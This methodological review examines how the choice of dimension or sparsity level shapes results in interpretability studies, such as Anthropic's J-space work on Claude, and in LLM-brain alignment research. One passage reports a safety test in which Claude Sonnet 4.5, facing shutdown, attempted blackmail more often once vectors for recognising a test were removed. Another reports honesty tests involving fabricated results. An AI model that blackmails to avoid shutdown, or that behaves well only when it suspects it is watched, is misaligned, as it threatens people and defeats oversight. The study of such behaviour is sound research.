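The refusal bootstrap covers only the subspaces without decision directions, so the stability of the subspaces that Sharma and colleagues removed is unknown. It also covers only r = 2. Repeating it at r = 1 and r = 3 would show whether two dimensions are more stable than one, as Sharma and colleagues argue. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which edits language-specific neurons, uses variation across bootstrap samples as well as the gaps between singular values to choose the dimension.

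## Anthropic's J-space, defined by a sparsity level

In the cases so far, k was the dimension of a linear subspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, k is a sparsity level. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compute one direction for every token in the vocabulary and allow at most k of these directions to be active at once. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space. They argue that it holds the concepts a model can report and reason with, while most of the model's processing takes place outside it. Several of the numbers behind this argument depend on k.

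### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. The construction for a layer ℓ has three steps.

1. Change the activation at one position very slightly, and record how the final activations change at that position and all later ones. For small changes the relationship is linear, so a d × d matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it.
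2. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer, J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.
3. Multiply J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token.

The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the lens vectors, one per token. Apart from a normalisation step, a token's score is the dot product of the activation with that token's lens vector.

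The Jacobian for a single passage mixes a general tendency to say a word with that passage's particular use of it. Averaging over many passages leaves mainly the general tendency. An older method, the logit lens, skips the first two steps and applies W_U directly to the activation, which is equivalent to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix.

For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks *spider* high in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it predicts the next token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore focus on the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through, which they call the workspace layers.

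### A union of cones

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so the lens vectors may span the entire residual stream. In the workspace layers they do span most of it. The dimension of their span therefore says little about how much an activation uses them. The J-space is instead the set of all vectors

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and at most k of them above 0,

where the vᵢ are the lens vectors. Each choice of k lens vectors gives a k-dimensional cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 25, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

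Unlike a linear subspace, the J-space doesn't always contain the sums and reverses of its members. Suppose three lens vectors lie in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. With k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays. The sum of the first two vectors points at 60 degrees, so it isn't on any of the rays. The reverses of the lens vectors aren't on the rays either. The table gives the average share of squared length that each object captures from a vector pointing in a random direction.

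| k | Fixed linear subspace | Union of cones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (a line) | 71% (three rays) |
| 2 | 100% (the plane) | 100% (the plane) |

The rays capture more because the analyst uses whichever ray is closest, and it is never more than 60 degrees away.

As with nested subspaces, the J-space for k contains the J-space for every smaller k, so the best possible fit never gets worse as k grows. Carathéodory's theorem implies that any nonnegative combination of the lens vectors can be written with at most d of them, so the J-space for k = d contains all such combinations, however large the vocabulary.

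The paper's formal appendix is inconsistent about whether weights must be nonnegative. Its text describes cones, but its formula for the distance to the J-space projects onto the full linear span of the k vectors, which also allows negative weights. In the plane, this would replace the three rays with three lines and raise the captured share at k = 1 from 71% to 91%. So two analysts who both report k = 25 could be measuring different sets.

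### Chance levels when the analyst searches for the best vectors

The chance level of k/d holds only if the analyst fixes the subspace before looking at the activation, but the J-space decomposition selects its vectors separately for each activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use gradient pursuit, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the lens vector that best matches the unexplained part of the activation and adjusts the vectors' weights.

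Such a search captures a good deal of an activation even when the directions it chooses from are random. The values below are estimates for an activation with 4,096 entries and a choice of 100,000 random directions, based on the distribution of the largest of many random cosines.

| k | Fixed random subspace | Best k of 100,000 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | about 0.5% |
| 16 | 0.4% | about 5.5% |
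| 25 | 0.6% | about 8% |

By the usual formula, a share of 8% at k = 25 would be 13 times chance, but the search would find about the same share using random directions. A fair control for a sparse decomposition therefore requires the same search over an equally large set of random vectors.

### Occupancy

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call k "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it between experiments, but usually keep it at 25 or below. The limit comes from a measurement they call occupancy. They reconstruct an activation with more and more lens vectors, and do the same with a control set of random directions of the same size. Occupancy is the k at which adding another lens vector improves the reconstruction less than adding another random direction does. This method resembles parallel analysis, with lens vectors in place of principal components.

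Here is an invented example, with all values in percent of the activation's squared length.

| Vectors used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the latest lens vector | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Added by the latest random direction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total for lens vectors | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Total in excess of random | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

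The fifth lens vector adds less than the fifth random direction, so the occupancy is 5. In Sonnet 4.5, the median occupancy was near zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at about 25 in the workspace layers, with considerable variation between contexts.

At five workspace layers, the researchers set k to the median occupancy and computed how much more variance the lens vectors explained than the random control. The excess never went above 10%, which is the basis for the finding that the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance. As the example shows, the excess peaks just before the two improvement curves cross, so a k near the occupancy gives roughly the largest excess of any k.

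The total share keeps rising with k after the excess starts to fall. The paper first describes the 10% limit as the J-space component's share of the total variance, without mentioning that the share captured by random directions is subtracted. If random directions captured 8%, as in the 4,096-dimensional estimate above, an excess of 10% would mean a total of 18%. Anyone who quotes the limit should add that it applies to the excess over random directions, at a k of about 25.

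The share also depends on which vectors are available, because adding vectors to the set can only enlarge the J-space at a given k. In an extension of the method, the researchers trained a second model to propose short phrases for an activation in Claude Haiku 4.5, each with its own direction. These directions explained 31% of the variance on average, but the activations had been rescaled to vary equally in all directions, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 10%.

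A separate analysis avoids choosing k. It tested whether the scores of each of about a million features from a sparse autoencoder were concentrated on a few lens vectors. After excluding features that mainly predict the next token, at most about 15% met this criterion. This supports the claim that most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space, although the test also depends on a threshold.

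### Active vectors and separate concepts

Several lens vectors may describe the same concept, so a model with an occupancy of 25 may hold fewer than 25 concepts at once. To get closer to a count of concepts, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words and applied the lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in any workspace layer.

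When the words in the list were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were present at any comma, and this number did not grow as the list went on. When the words all came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The researchers conclude that the model represents the category through the vectors of its members rather than recalling each word separately.

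The cutoff of 25 in this experiment is a rank, so it differs from the k of the sparse decomposition. Two similar vectors, such as those for *limit* and *Limit*, can both rank near the top, but the decomposition may need only one of them. The researchers varied the rank cutoff near the end of the lists, using words that never appear in the prompt as a control, and report that the main pattern did not depend on the cutoff.

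Pooling across layers greatly increases the counts. Six unrelated words were present across layers, but only one or two at a single layer. At most 25 tokens can rank in the top 25 at one layer, so the count of nearly 80 related words is possible only because different layers contribute different words. Depending on what is counted, the same model's capacity is about 25 vectors at one layer, six unrelated words across layers, or one or two unrelated words at one layer.

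### Swapping two lens vectors

The main causal test exchanges two concepts. If V has the lens vectors of the original word and its replacement as columns, the patched activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h.

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the activation's two coordinates, and σ swaps them. Swapping *spider* and *ant* in the earlier example changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

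This is patching in a two-dimensional subspace, so it doesn't depend on the sparsity level. The two directions come from an average over unrelated text, whereas distributed alignment search trains its directions to produce the desired answer. The way these directions were found is therefore much less able to create the effect.

On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another test, success varied with the kind of concept. Swapping one country for another gave the right new capital, language or other fact in 42 of 48 trials, while swapping number words worked in none of 48. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total across four categories from 76 to 101 successes in 192 trials. Most failures occurred when the original word's vector was only weakly active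 before the swap.

The vector for *spider* might contain some of the direction for *8*, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the intermediate concept.

### Concept vectors at k = 16 and k = 25

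The sparsity level matters when the researchers test whether the J-space has a special role or any representation of a concept would work as well. To get a vector for each concept without using the lens, they recorded the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit with k = 16 to split the vector into a J-space part and a remainder.

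The J-space part held a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. In the test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swaps within the J-space part put the replacement item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps within the remainder.

A similar experiment set k = 25 and used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The researchers averaged activations over prompts that imply the same intermediate concept in different ways, then split the average as before.

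| | Named items, k = 16 | Intermediate steps, k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| What counts as success | Replacement among top five | Expected answer ranked first |
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In both experiments, a small part of the variance accounts for most of the effect. Later layers could rebuild the concept in the J-space from the remainder. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values (last row), the remainder had almost no effect.

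We can't isolate the effect of k by comparing the two columns, because the tasks, the vectors and the definition of success also differ. The remainder was stronger at k = 25, even though a larger k moves more of the vector into the J-space part and so might be expected to weaken the remainder. This suggests that the difference between the tasks outweighed any effect of k.

Varying k would be particularly useful in the first experiment. At k = 1, the J-space part of the vector for *rugby* is probably just the lens vector for *rugby*. Pure lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 59% for the J-space part at k = 16. The 15 additional vectors may therefore dilute the effect, and the success rate might fall as k rises from 1 to 16. At k = d, the remainder would be close to zero if the lens vectors can express almost any activation, so comparing the J-space part with it would be meaningless.

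The first experiment also rescaled all changes to the same size. The J-space part has only 6.5% of the variance, so it is naturally about 3.8 times shorter than the remainder. The result therefore shows that the J-space part's direction is much more effective per unit of length, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size. In a related experiment, however, the remainder had little effect even at several times the strength.

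The shares of variance that the J-space part captures are hard to interpret because the researchers did not correct them for chance. In the estimates above, a search over random directions captures about 5.5% at k = 16, close to the reported 6% to 7%. Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet 4.5, and a wider model would have a lower chance level. The evidence that the J-space part is special therefore comes almost entirely from the swaps.

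### Tasks that do not use the J-space

Sometimes a swap has no effect on a task even though the model clearly uses the information. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was evident but not stated, and replaced the lens vector for that language with the vector for another language. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

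They found the same split for the number of characters in a line. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a text with fixed line widths, number words did not appear in the lens, and swapping their vectors did not move the line break. When they asked for the count, number words appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the six-dimensional subspace for this count did move the line break. The results come from different models, but together they suggest that a model can hold the same quantity in two formats. An analyst who tested only the lens vectors would conclude that the model doesn't use the count to break lines. Increasing k might not help if the vectors for number words point in the wrong directions.

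### Ablation at k = 10

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position in a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any token among the ten most likely outputs of an unedited run, so that the ablation would affect reasoning more than the choice of the next token.

The light, medium and heavy versions differ only in the range of layers. All three use k = 10, so they are not a sweep over k. The heavy version lowered accuracy on two-step questions from near the maximum to near zero. It hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or extracting answers from a text. Translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

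Ablating ten active vectors differs from ablating a single ten-dimensional subspace. The ten vectors change across positions and layers, so the ablation may remove hundreds of different directions over a long text. The ablation also selects vectors by activity rather than by pursuit, so several of the ten can be near-duplicates, and the ten together might cover only three or four concepts.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked models to describe their stream of consciousness. Removing the ten most active vectors (k = 10) in the first third of the workspace layers made the answers much more mechanical in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They report that a larger k, later layers or both tended to make the answers less coherent. This is a good reason to limit k, since a score for experiential language means little if the text has broken down. The same reason doesn't apply to smaller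 values, and results at k = 1, 2 and 5 would show whether the answers become mechanical gradually or only when many vectors are removed.

The controls are stricter than in most of the studies discussed so far because each one changed the activation by the same amount as the real ablation, at the same layer and position. The answers stayed close to normal under each control. An extended set of controls for Sonnet 4.5 dampened activations along either one or ten directions taken from other sources, including the model's own activations on unrelated text. The experiment therefore varied the number of directions in the controls but not in the J-space ablation.

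### Removing a fixed list of words

Other ablations remove the same list of lens vectors everywhere, so they remove an ordinary linear subspace whose dimension is at most the number of vectors on the list. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The model often remarked that this looked like a test. Removing 28 vectors for tokens such as *fake*, *fictional* and *scenario* reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from 71% to 3% and raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180.

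This suggests that recognising the test contributed to the good behaviour. But removing the vectors also makes the model less likely to write these words, and what it writes in its reasoning influences what it does next. Removing 28 equally active but unrelated lens vectors would show how much any removal of this size changes the behaviour.

Another experiment used different list sizes in two tests. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted, then measured its honesty without interruptions, using a score where lower is better.

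| | Fabricated results | Deceptive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors removed | 176 | 63 |
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Removing 176 vectors reversed most of the improvement on the first test, while removing 63 reversed about half of the improvement on the second. The researchers suggest that the remaining half may depend on words outside their list or on changes the lens does not detect. The shorter list could also explain the smaller reversal, and repeating the second test with lists of different lengths would help to check this.

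The untrained model is a control. Its score did not change on the first test, so general damage is unlikely to explain the trained model's rise of 0.15. On the second test, the untrained model's score rose by 0.10, more than half of the trained model's rise of 0.18. Much of that rise may therefore be unrelated to the training.

### Sweeps in the appendices and results on other models

The appendices contain several sweeps, but none varies k for the swaps or the ablations. The closest is a comparison of lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept. The researchers measured how often that concept was among the top k tokens as k varied, and reported the area under the curve with k on a logarithmic scale. Moving a word from rank 100 to rank 10 therefore counts as much as moving it from 10 to 1. The Jacobian lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt,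 though only slightly on two. This result doesn't depend on one favourable cutoff, but the comparison only tests reading concepts, not changing them.

In tests with 1 to 1,000 passages in the average, ten were enough to outperform the other lenses, and more brought only modest gains. Similarly, in Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, a lens averaged over only 25 passages reproduced several of the main findings. On some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept at the same layers, so the control that separated the two in Sonnet 4.5 is less convincing for those prompts.

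The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting GPT-2's own next token in all 11 layers tested of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. This is only weak evidence against the method, because in Sonnet 4.5 it was also the worst of three lenses at this task but the best at finding intermediate concepts. More concerning, it also did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 at predicting tokens further ahead, which its construction should favour. These tests did not measure how well it finds intermediate concepts, and both GPT-2 models are very small by current standards.

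One of the GPT-2 tests shows how a sparsity setting can produce a false success. With all but the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ set to zero, the Jacobian lens won in 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top prediction was always one of the same nine tokens, all common filler such as commas and spaces.

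## Predicting brain activity from a few model dimensions

Neuroscientists use language-model activations to predict the brain activity of people who hear the same words. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A low-rank space captures linear alignment between LLM and human neural activity*, report that a few dozen dimensions of the activations are enough if the analyst chooses them for how well they predict the brain recordings. Reaching comparable accuracy with principal components generally takes hundreds of them.

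### Recordings, models and the full-dimensional baseline

Paris and Finn used three existing datasets.

| Dataset | Recording method | Participants | Material | Sites analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast | Electrodes on the brain's surface | 9 | A 30-minute podcast | 1,200 electrodes |
| Brain Treebank | Electrodes inside the brain | 3 | The film *Cars 2*, about 8,000 words | 439 electrodes |
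| Deep fMRI | Brain scans | 8 | Spoken stories over five sessions | 618,587 voxels |

They analysed the strength of each electrode's electrical activity between 70 and 200 Hz around the time of each word. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures slower changes in blood oxygen in small volumes called voxels. They kept every site that at least one layer of one model predicted significantly better than it predicted time-shifted recordings. This standard is lenient. In the Podcast data, no single layer significantly predicted more than 638 electrodes, so every analysis of one layer included at least 562 electrodes that the layer did not significantly predict.

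The activations came from five depths in each of GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa Large, and in a version of GPT-2 with random weights. As a further comparison, Paris and Finn used GloVe word embeddings, which ignore context.

Their baseline is ridge regression on all d entries of the activation. Let X hold one activation per row and Y the matching recordings, with one column per site. The weights are

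W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

Cross-validation sets the penalty λ, which keeps the weights small to reduce overfitting. The score for a site is the correlation between its predicted and recorded activity on held-out words or, for fMRI, on a held-out story.

### Reduced-rank regression

Each column of W holds the d weights for one site. Reduced-rank regression (RRR) forces all these columns into a k-dimensional subspace. It looks for the matrix B of rank k that minimises

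‖Y − XB‖²_F,

and finds it in three steps.

1. Fit W and compute the predicted recordings, XW.
2. Apply PCA to XW and write the top k components as the columns of a matrix R. Each component is a pattern of activity across the recording sites.
3. Set B = WRRᵀ.

The columns of WR span the subspace of the activations that the predictions use. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, explain why PCA appears in the second step. Without a penalty, the error Y − XW is perpendicular to everything that one can build from the columns of X, so

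‖Y − XB‖²_F = ‖Y − XW‖²_F + ‖XW − XB‖²_F.

Only the last term depends on B. The best B therefore gives the closest rank-k approximation to the predictions XW, which PCA provides. The same steps solve the problem with a ridge penalty if W is the ridge solution.

Paris and Finn then project the activations onto the k-dimensional subspace and fit a new ridge regression from the k coordinates to each site. They do the same with the top k principal components of the activations, so the two curves differ only in the choice of subspace. At k = d, both curves should meet the baseline.

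The number of recording sites caps k. With a single electrode, W has one column, so k = 1 always suffices, even if that column combines hundreds of features of the text. The same is true for a thousand electrodes that all record the same signal. In RRR, k only has to equal the number of distinct response patterns that the activations can predict, which may be much smaller than the number of linguistic features that produce those patterns.

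### A predictive direction with little variance

A small example shows how far the two methods can differ. Let an activation have four independent coordinates with variances of 100, 25, 4 and 1, and let two electrodes record

y₁ = 0.5x₃ + 4x₄ + noise,

y₂ = −x₃ + 2x₄ + noise.

The fourth coordinate contributes (4² + 2²) × 1 = 20 units of predictable variance across the two electrodes, and the third contributes (0.5² + 1²) × 4 = 5. The first two coordinates contribute none, although they account for 96% of the activation variance.

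| k | Activation variance explained by PCA | Predictable variance captured by PCA | Predictable variance captured by RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 20% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RRR starts with the fourth coordinate, which holds only 0.8% of the activation variance. A 99% variance threshold would keep three principal components and lose 80% of the predictable signal.

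A strong ridge penalty can remove this advantage. It multiplies the weights on a coordinate with variance s by s / (s + c), where c is the penalty divided by the number of samples. With c = 4, the weights on the fourth coordinate shrink to a fifth and those on the third to a half. The fourth coordinate then contributes 0.8 to the predicted recordings and the third contributes 1.25, so RRR selects the third first and captures 20% at k = 1 instead of 80%. The penalty thus pushes RRR towards high-variance directions, and RRR's results depend on the penalty as well as on k.

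### Tens of dimensions against hundreds

Paris and Finn mostly doubled k from one test to the next, up to the full width of the activations. To summarise each curve, they computed the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the scores across sites at every k. The saturation rank is the smallest k at which each of the five percentiles has reached 99% of its highest value. They left out any percentile whose highest correlation was 0.005 or less.

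RRR saturated at tens of dimensions in all three datasets, with a mean of 20 in the Podcast data, while PCA generally needed hundreds. Paris and Finn report that RRR needed 1% to 3% of the original dimensions. This percentage depends on the model's width, since 20 dimensions are 2.6% of the activation dimensions in GPT-2 and 0.5% in Llama 3 8B.

Part of the gap follows from how RRR is defined. Without a penalty, it has the lowest squared error on the training data of any linear prediction of rank k, so regression on k principal components cannot beat it there. The definition doesn't guarantee a gap on held-out recordings, but the measured gap there is large.

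The size also depends on the criterion. RRR saturated earlier than PCA at every threshold that Paris and Finn tried, but the difference grew as they raised the threshold. Lowering the cutoff for uninformative percentiles from 0.005 to 0 increased the saturation rank by about 1,000 for some combinations of model and layer. Excluding such weak correlations is reasonable, but the increase shows that the percentile that saturates last can determine the result. The criterion can also miss dimensions that matter to only a small share of voxels. If only 1% of the voxels needed an additional direction, more than 6,000 voxels would lose accuracy without it, yet the five percentiles would hardly change.

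### Why prediction can peak below the full dimension

RRR with few dimensions often predicted the recordings better than the full baseline. For Llama 3 8B, the baseline estimates 4,096 weights per electrode from at most about 8,000 words of the film. The ridge penalty limits the resulting errors but doesn't eliminate them. RRR finds its directions using all the electrodes together, then estimates only k weights per electrode. PCA reduces the number of weights by just as much, but Paris and Finn saw no such improvement with it. The gain must therefore depend on which directions are kept, not just on how many.

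Each additional direction adds some predictable variance and some estimation error. Suppose the i-th direction adds 1/i² units of predictable variance, so the true number of predictive directions has no limit, and estimating its weights from n samples costs 10/n units. Held-out accuracy then improves only while 1/i² is greater than 10/n, which puts the peak at about

k = √(n/10).

Prediction accuracy peaks near k = 10 with 1,000 samples, k = 20 with 4,000 and k = 40 with 16,000. The error from fitting each added dimension is also proportional to the noise variance, so recordings with four times that variance would halve the k at the peak. A curve that peaks at 20 dimensions is therefore compatible with a true relationship that involves many more.

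### Other listeners and other recordings

Directions that RRR finds in one person's recordings could reflect that person's noise. To test this, Paris and Finn learned the subspace from all participants but one, and used the remaining participant's recordings only to fit the weights on the subspace's k coordinates. Tens of dimensions were again enough. In the Podcast and fMRI data, these subspaces needed about as many dimensions as subspaces fitted with the held-out participant included. The difference was larger for the film, which had only two other participants to learn from.

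Subspaces transferred less well between datasets. A subspace from another dataset needed more dimensions to reach its best accuracy than one from the same dataset, but fewer than principal components from that other dataset. Some of the loss probably comes from the change of text, because principal components also transferred poorly between these datasets.

The subspace that RRR finds also seems to depend on how the brain activity was recorded. Paris and Finn measured how much better they could decode various features of the words from RRR subspaces than from PCA subspaces of the same size. The pattern of gains across features was similar in the two electrode datasets (correlation 0.70), but neither resembled the pattern for fMRI (correlations −0.11 and −0.12).

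An RRR subspace can also contain information that the model never received. Speech loudness was easier to decode from RRR subspaces than from PCA subspaces, although the models received only a transcript. Paris and Finn suggest that the RRR subspace retains properties of the text that vary with loudness.

They include the randomly initialised GPT-2 among the models for which 1% to 3% of the dimensions suffice, so training is not necessary for a low rank. But the random model is a weak predictor. Its last layer significantly predicted activity at 90 Podcast electrodes, compared with 541 for the trained GPT-2's last layer.

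### The communication subspace

Neuroscientists were already using RRR to relate two areas of the brain. Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, used dimensionality reduction to study V1 and V2, two areas that process visual input. They found that fluctuations in V2 were related to only a small subset of the activity patterns in V1, and they called this subset a communication subspace. Semedo (2018), in *Inter-area communication in the brain*, describes the experiment in detail.

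Three anaesthetised macaques saw moving gratings at eight orientations, 400 times each. Counting each neuron's spikes in ten intervals per presentation gave 4,000 samples per orientation. Semedo subtracted the average response, which left only the fluctuations between presentations of the same grating. He used a group of V1 neurons to predict the fluctuations in V2 and, for comparison, those in a separate group of V1 neurons. The two target groups had the same number of neurons and similar firing rates.

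The number of dimensions, k, was chosen by applying the one-standard-error rule to cross-validated accuracy. Predicting V2 activity took 2.2 dimensions on average and predicting the activity of other V1 neurons took 3.5, although the V1 source neurons explained a similar share of the fluctuations in both (15.2% and 12.9%).

The complexity of the target activity limits the rank, so Semedo measured it with factor analysis, which estimates how many independent fluctuations the neurons in a group share. V2 had more dimensions (5.0) than the V1 targets (3.7), so simpler activity in V2 doesn't explain why fewer dimensions were enough to predict it. Prediction within V1 used almost as many dimensions as the target contained, while prediction of V2 used fewer than half.

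The strongest shared fluctuations in V1 predicted other V1 neurons nearly as well as the RRR directions did, but they were less useful for predicting V2. Paris and Finn found the same mismatch between variance and prediction in language models.

Wu and Pillow consider the term "communication subspace" misleading because RRR detects only correlations. A third area that drives both V1 and V2 could produce the same result without any signal passing between them.

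### How the recordings limit the rank

In the V1–V2 data, the estimated rank depended strongly on how many presentations Semedo used. With 100 instead of 400, he could identify only one dimension on average for either target, and the difference between V2 and V1 disappeared. The estimates were still rising as he added presentations.

Regularisation had a similar effect in a reanalysis by Wu and Pillow, which predicted the activity of 37 V2 neurons from that of 111 V1 neurons in one of the recordings. Accuracy peaked at k = 4 without a penalty and at k = 7 with one, because the penalty reduced the overfitting that had hidden the weaker dimensions. A well-chosen penalty can therefore reveal more directions, although one that is too strong can exclude a predictive direction with low variance, as in the example with four coordinates.

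Recording only some of the relevant neurons also lowers the estimate, mainly when the true rank is high. Semedo simulated 30 target neurons that depended on thousands of source neurons through a mapping of rank 30, with no noise in the targets. Using 100 of the source neurons, RRR found about 15 dimensions. In a version with a true rank of 5, it found 4.6. He concludes that his results show only that the V1–V2 relationship has fewer dimensions than the one within V1, not how many it has.

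Paris and Finn compare RRR with PCA on the same recordings, and the comparison is good evidence that the predictive directions differ from the directions of greatest variance. The claim that brain alignment occupies only 1% to 3% of the activation space is less secure, because better recordings might reveal more dimensions. They leave open whether the limit comes from coarse recordings or from brain signals that the model's activations lack.

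Repeating their sweep with subsets of the words and electrodes would help answer this. If the saturation rank kept rising up to the full dataset, the amount of data would probably be limiting it. One could also estimate how many dimensions of the recordings are reliable, as Semedo did with factor analysis. The fMRI participants heard the test story more than once, so one could count the dimensions of their response that recur across repetitions. If only tens of dimensions recurred, that would mean the recordings limit the rank. If hundreds did, the low rank would more likely reflect what the model and the brain have in common.

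## How to run and report a dimension sweep

Paris and Finn compared two curves, where a single k would have given only one point on each. Most other subspace analyses can also sweep the dimension and make a comparison at every k.

### A procedure

1. Before looking at any results, write down the range of k, the main measure and the headline k. If the data have to determine the headline k, write down the rule instead.
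2. Split the data. Fit the subspaces on one part and measure their effects on another. If a rule selects the headline k from measured effects, apply it to a third part.
3. Let k roughly double from one value to the next, because results usually change fastest at small k. With d = 4,096, doubling from 1 to d takes only 13 values. Include k = d where the method allows it, and k = 0 to check that the code leaves the activation unchanged.
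4. Use nested subspaces or fit a new one for each k, and say which. For refitted subspaces, report the overlap between each one and the next.
5. At every k, run the same analysis on several random subspaces and several variance-matched ones.
6. Repeat the whole curve, including the fitting, on resampled data and with different random seeds.
7. Plot the effect and the controls on the same axes, with k on a logarithmic scale. Mark the headline k and publish the numbers behind the plot.

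The train/test split has to apply to everything the analyst estimates, including the subspace. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained classifiers on the leading principal components of a model's activations. He estimated both the activation scaling and the components from the training data alone, so the test examples could not influence the subspace.

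Testing a subspace on held-out data can show that it is bad, but doesn't produce a better one. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, studied a search for the direction in which data have the lowest kurtosis, a measure that is low when the values form two separate clumps. With many irrelevant dimensions and few samples, the data look as clumped as possible along some direction of pure noise. In a large second sample, the true direction correctly ranked above the one the search had found, but this didn't help in practice because the true direction was never among the search's candidates. The remedy was to search fewer dimensions.

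Averaging over resamples can also create a curve that no single run produced. Suppose a one-dimensional concept lies on the third component in half the resamples and on the fifth in the other half. Each curve jumps from no effect to the full effect, but the average shows half the effect at k = 3 and k = 4. Plotting the individual curves faintly behind the average makes the jumps visible.

An error bar only covers what varies between repetitions. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) repeated an analysis of speech and text models with ten additional seeds, which changed the audio frames and tokens they sampled. The 95% confidence intervals were less than 0.002 wide, on a scale where 1 is the total variance. This shows that the choice of frames hardly affects the result, but not how much a different set of recordings would change it. Kazei drew 30 balanced subsamples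 of his questions for some tests and reported the lowest and highest results. He warns that this range measures the spread between subsamples, not the uncertainty from having these particular questions.

### An invented sweep

Suppose a study ablates k directions for some concept and measures the share of task accuracy the model loses. The control ablates a variance-matched subspace of the same dimension. The excess is the effect of ablating the concept directions minus the effect of the control ablation.

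| k | Effect | Control | Excess | Likely conclusion from this k alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | The concept hardly matters for the task |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.33 | The concept matters somewhat, and the ablation is very specific |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | The concept matters a great deal |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.50 | The concept matters a great deal, with some general damage |
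| 16 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.34 | Nearly half of the effect is general damage |
| 32 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 | The subspace is hardly better than its control |

Without a control, researchers would probably favour k = 32, where the effect is largest. Compared with the control, the effect at k = 32 is almost the weakest evidence in the table. The excess over the control peaks at k = 4, but the ratio of effect to control peaks at k = 2, where it is 17.5. Because the control is so small, a slight change in it can change the ratio a lot. If the control at k = 2 were 0.03 instead of 0.02, the ratio there would fall below 12, and k = 4 would have the higher ratio.

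The excess has to peak somewhere for any subspace that ever beats its control, because the two ablations are identical at k = 0 and k = d, which makes the excess zero at both ends. A peak at k = 4 therefore doesn't establish that the concept has four dimensions. The position of the peak also depends on the control. In a model that tolerates general damage less well, the control curve would rise earlier and could move the peak to a smaller k. The true maximum could also be at 3, 5, 6 or 7, which the grid skips.

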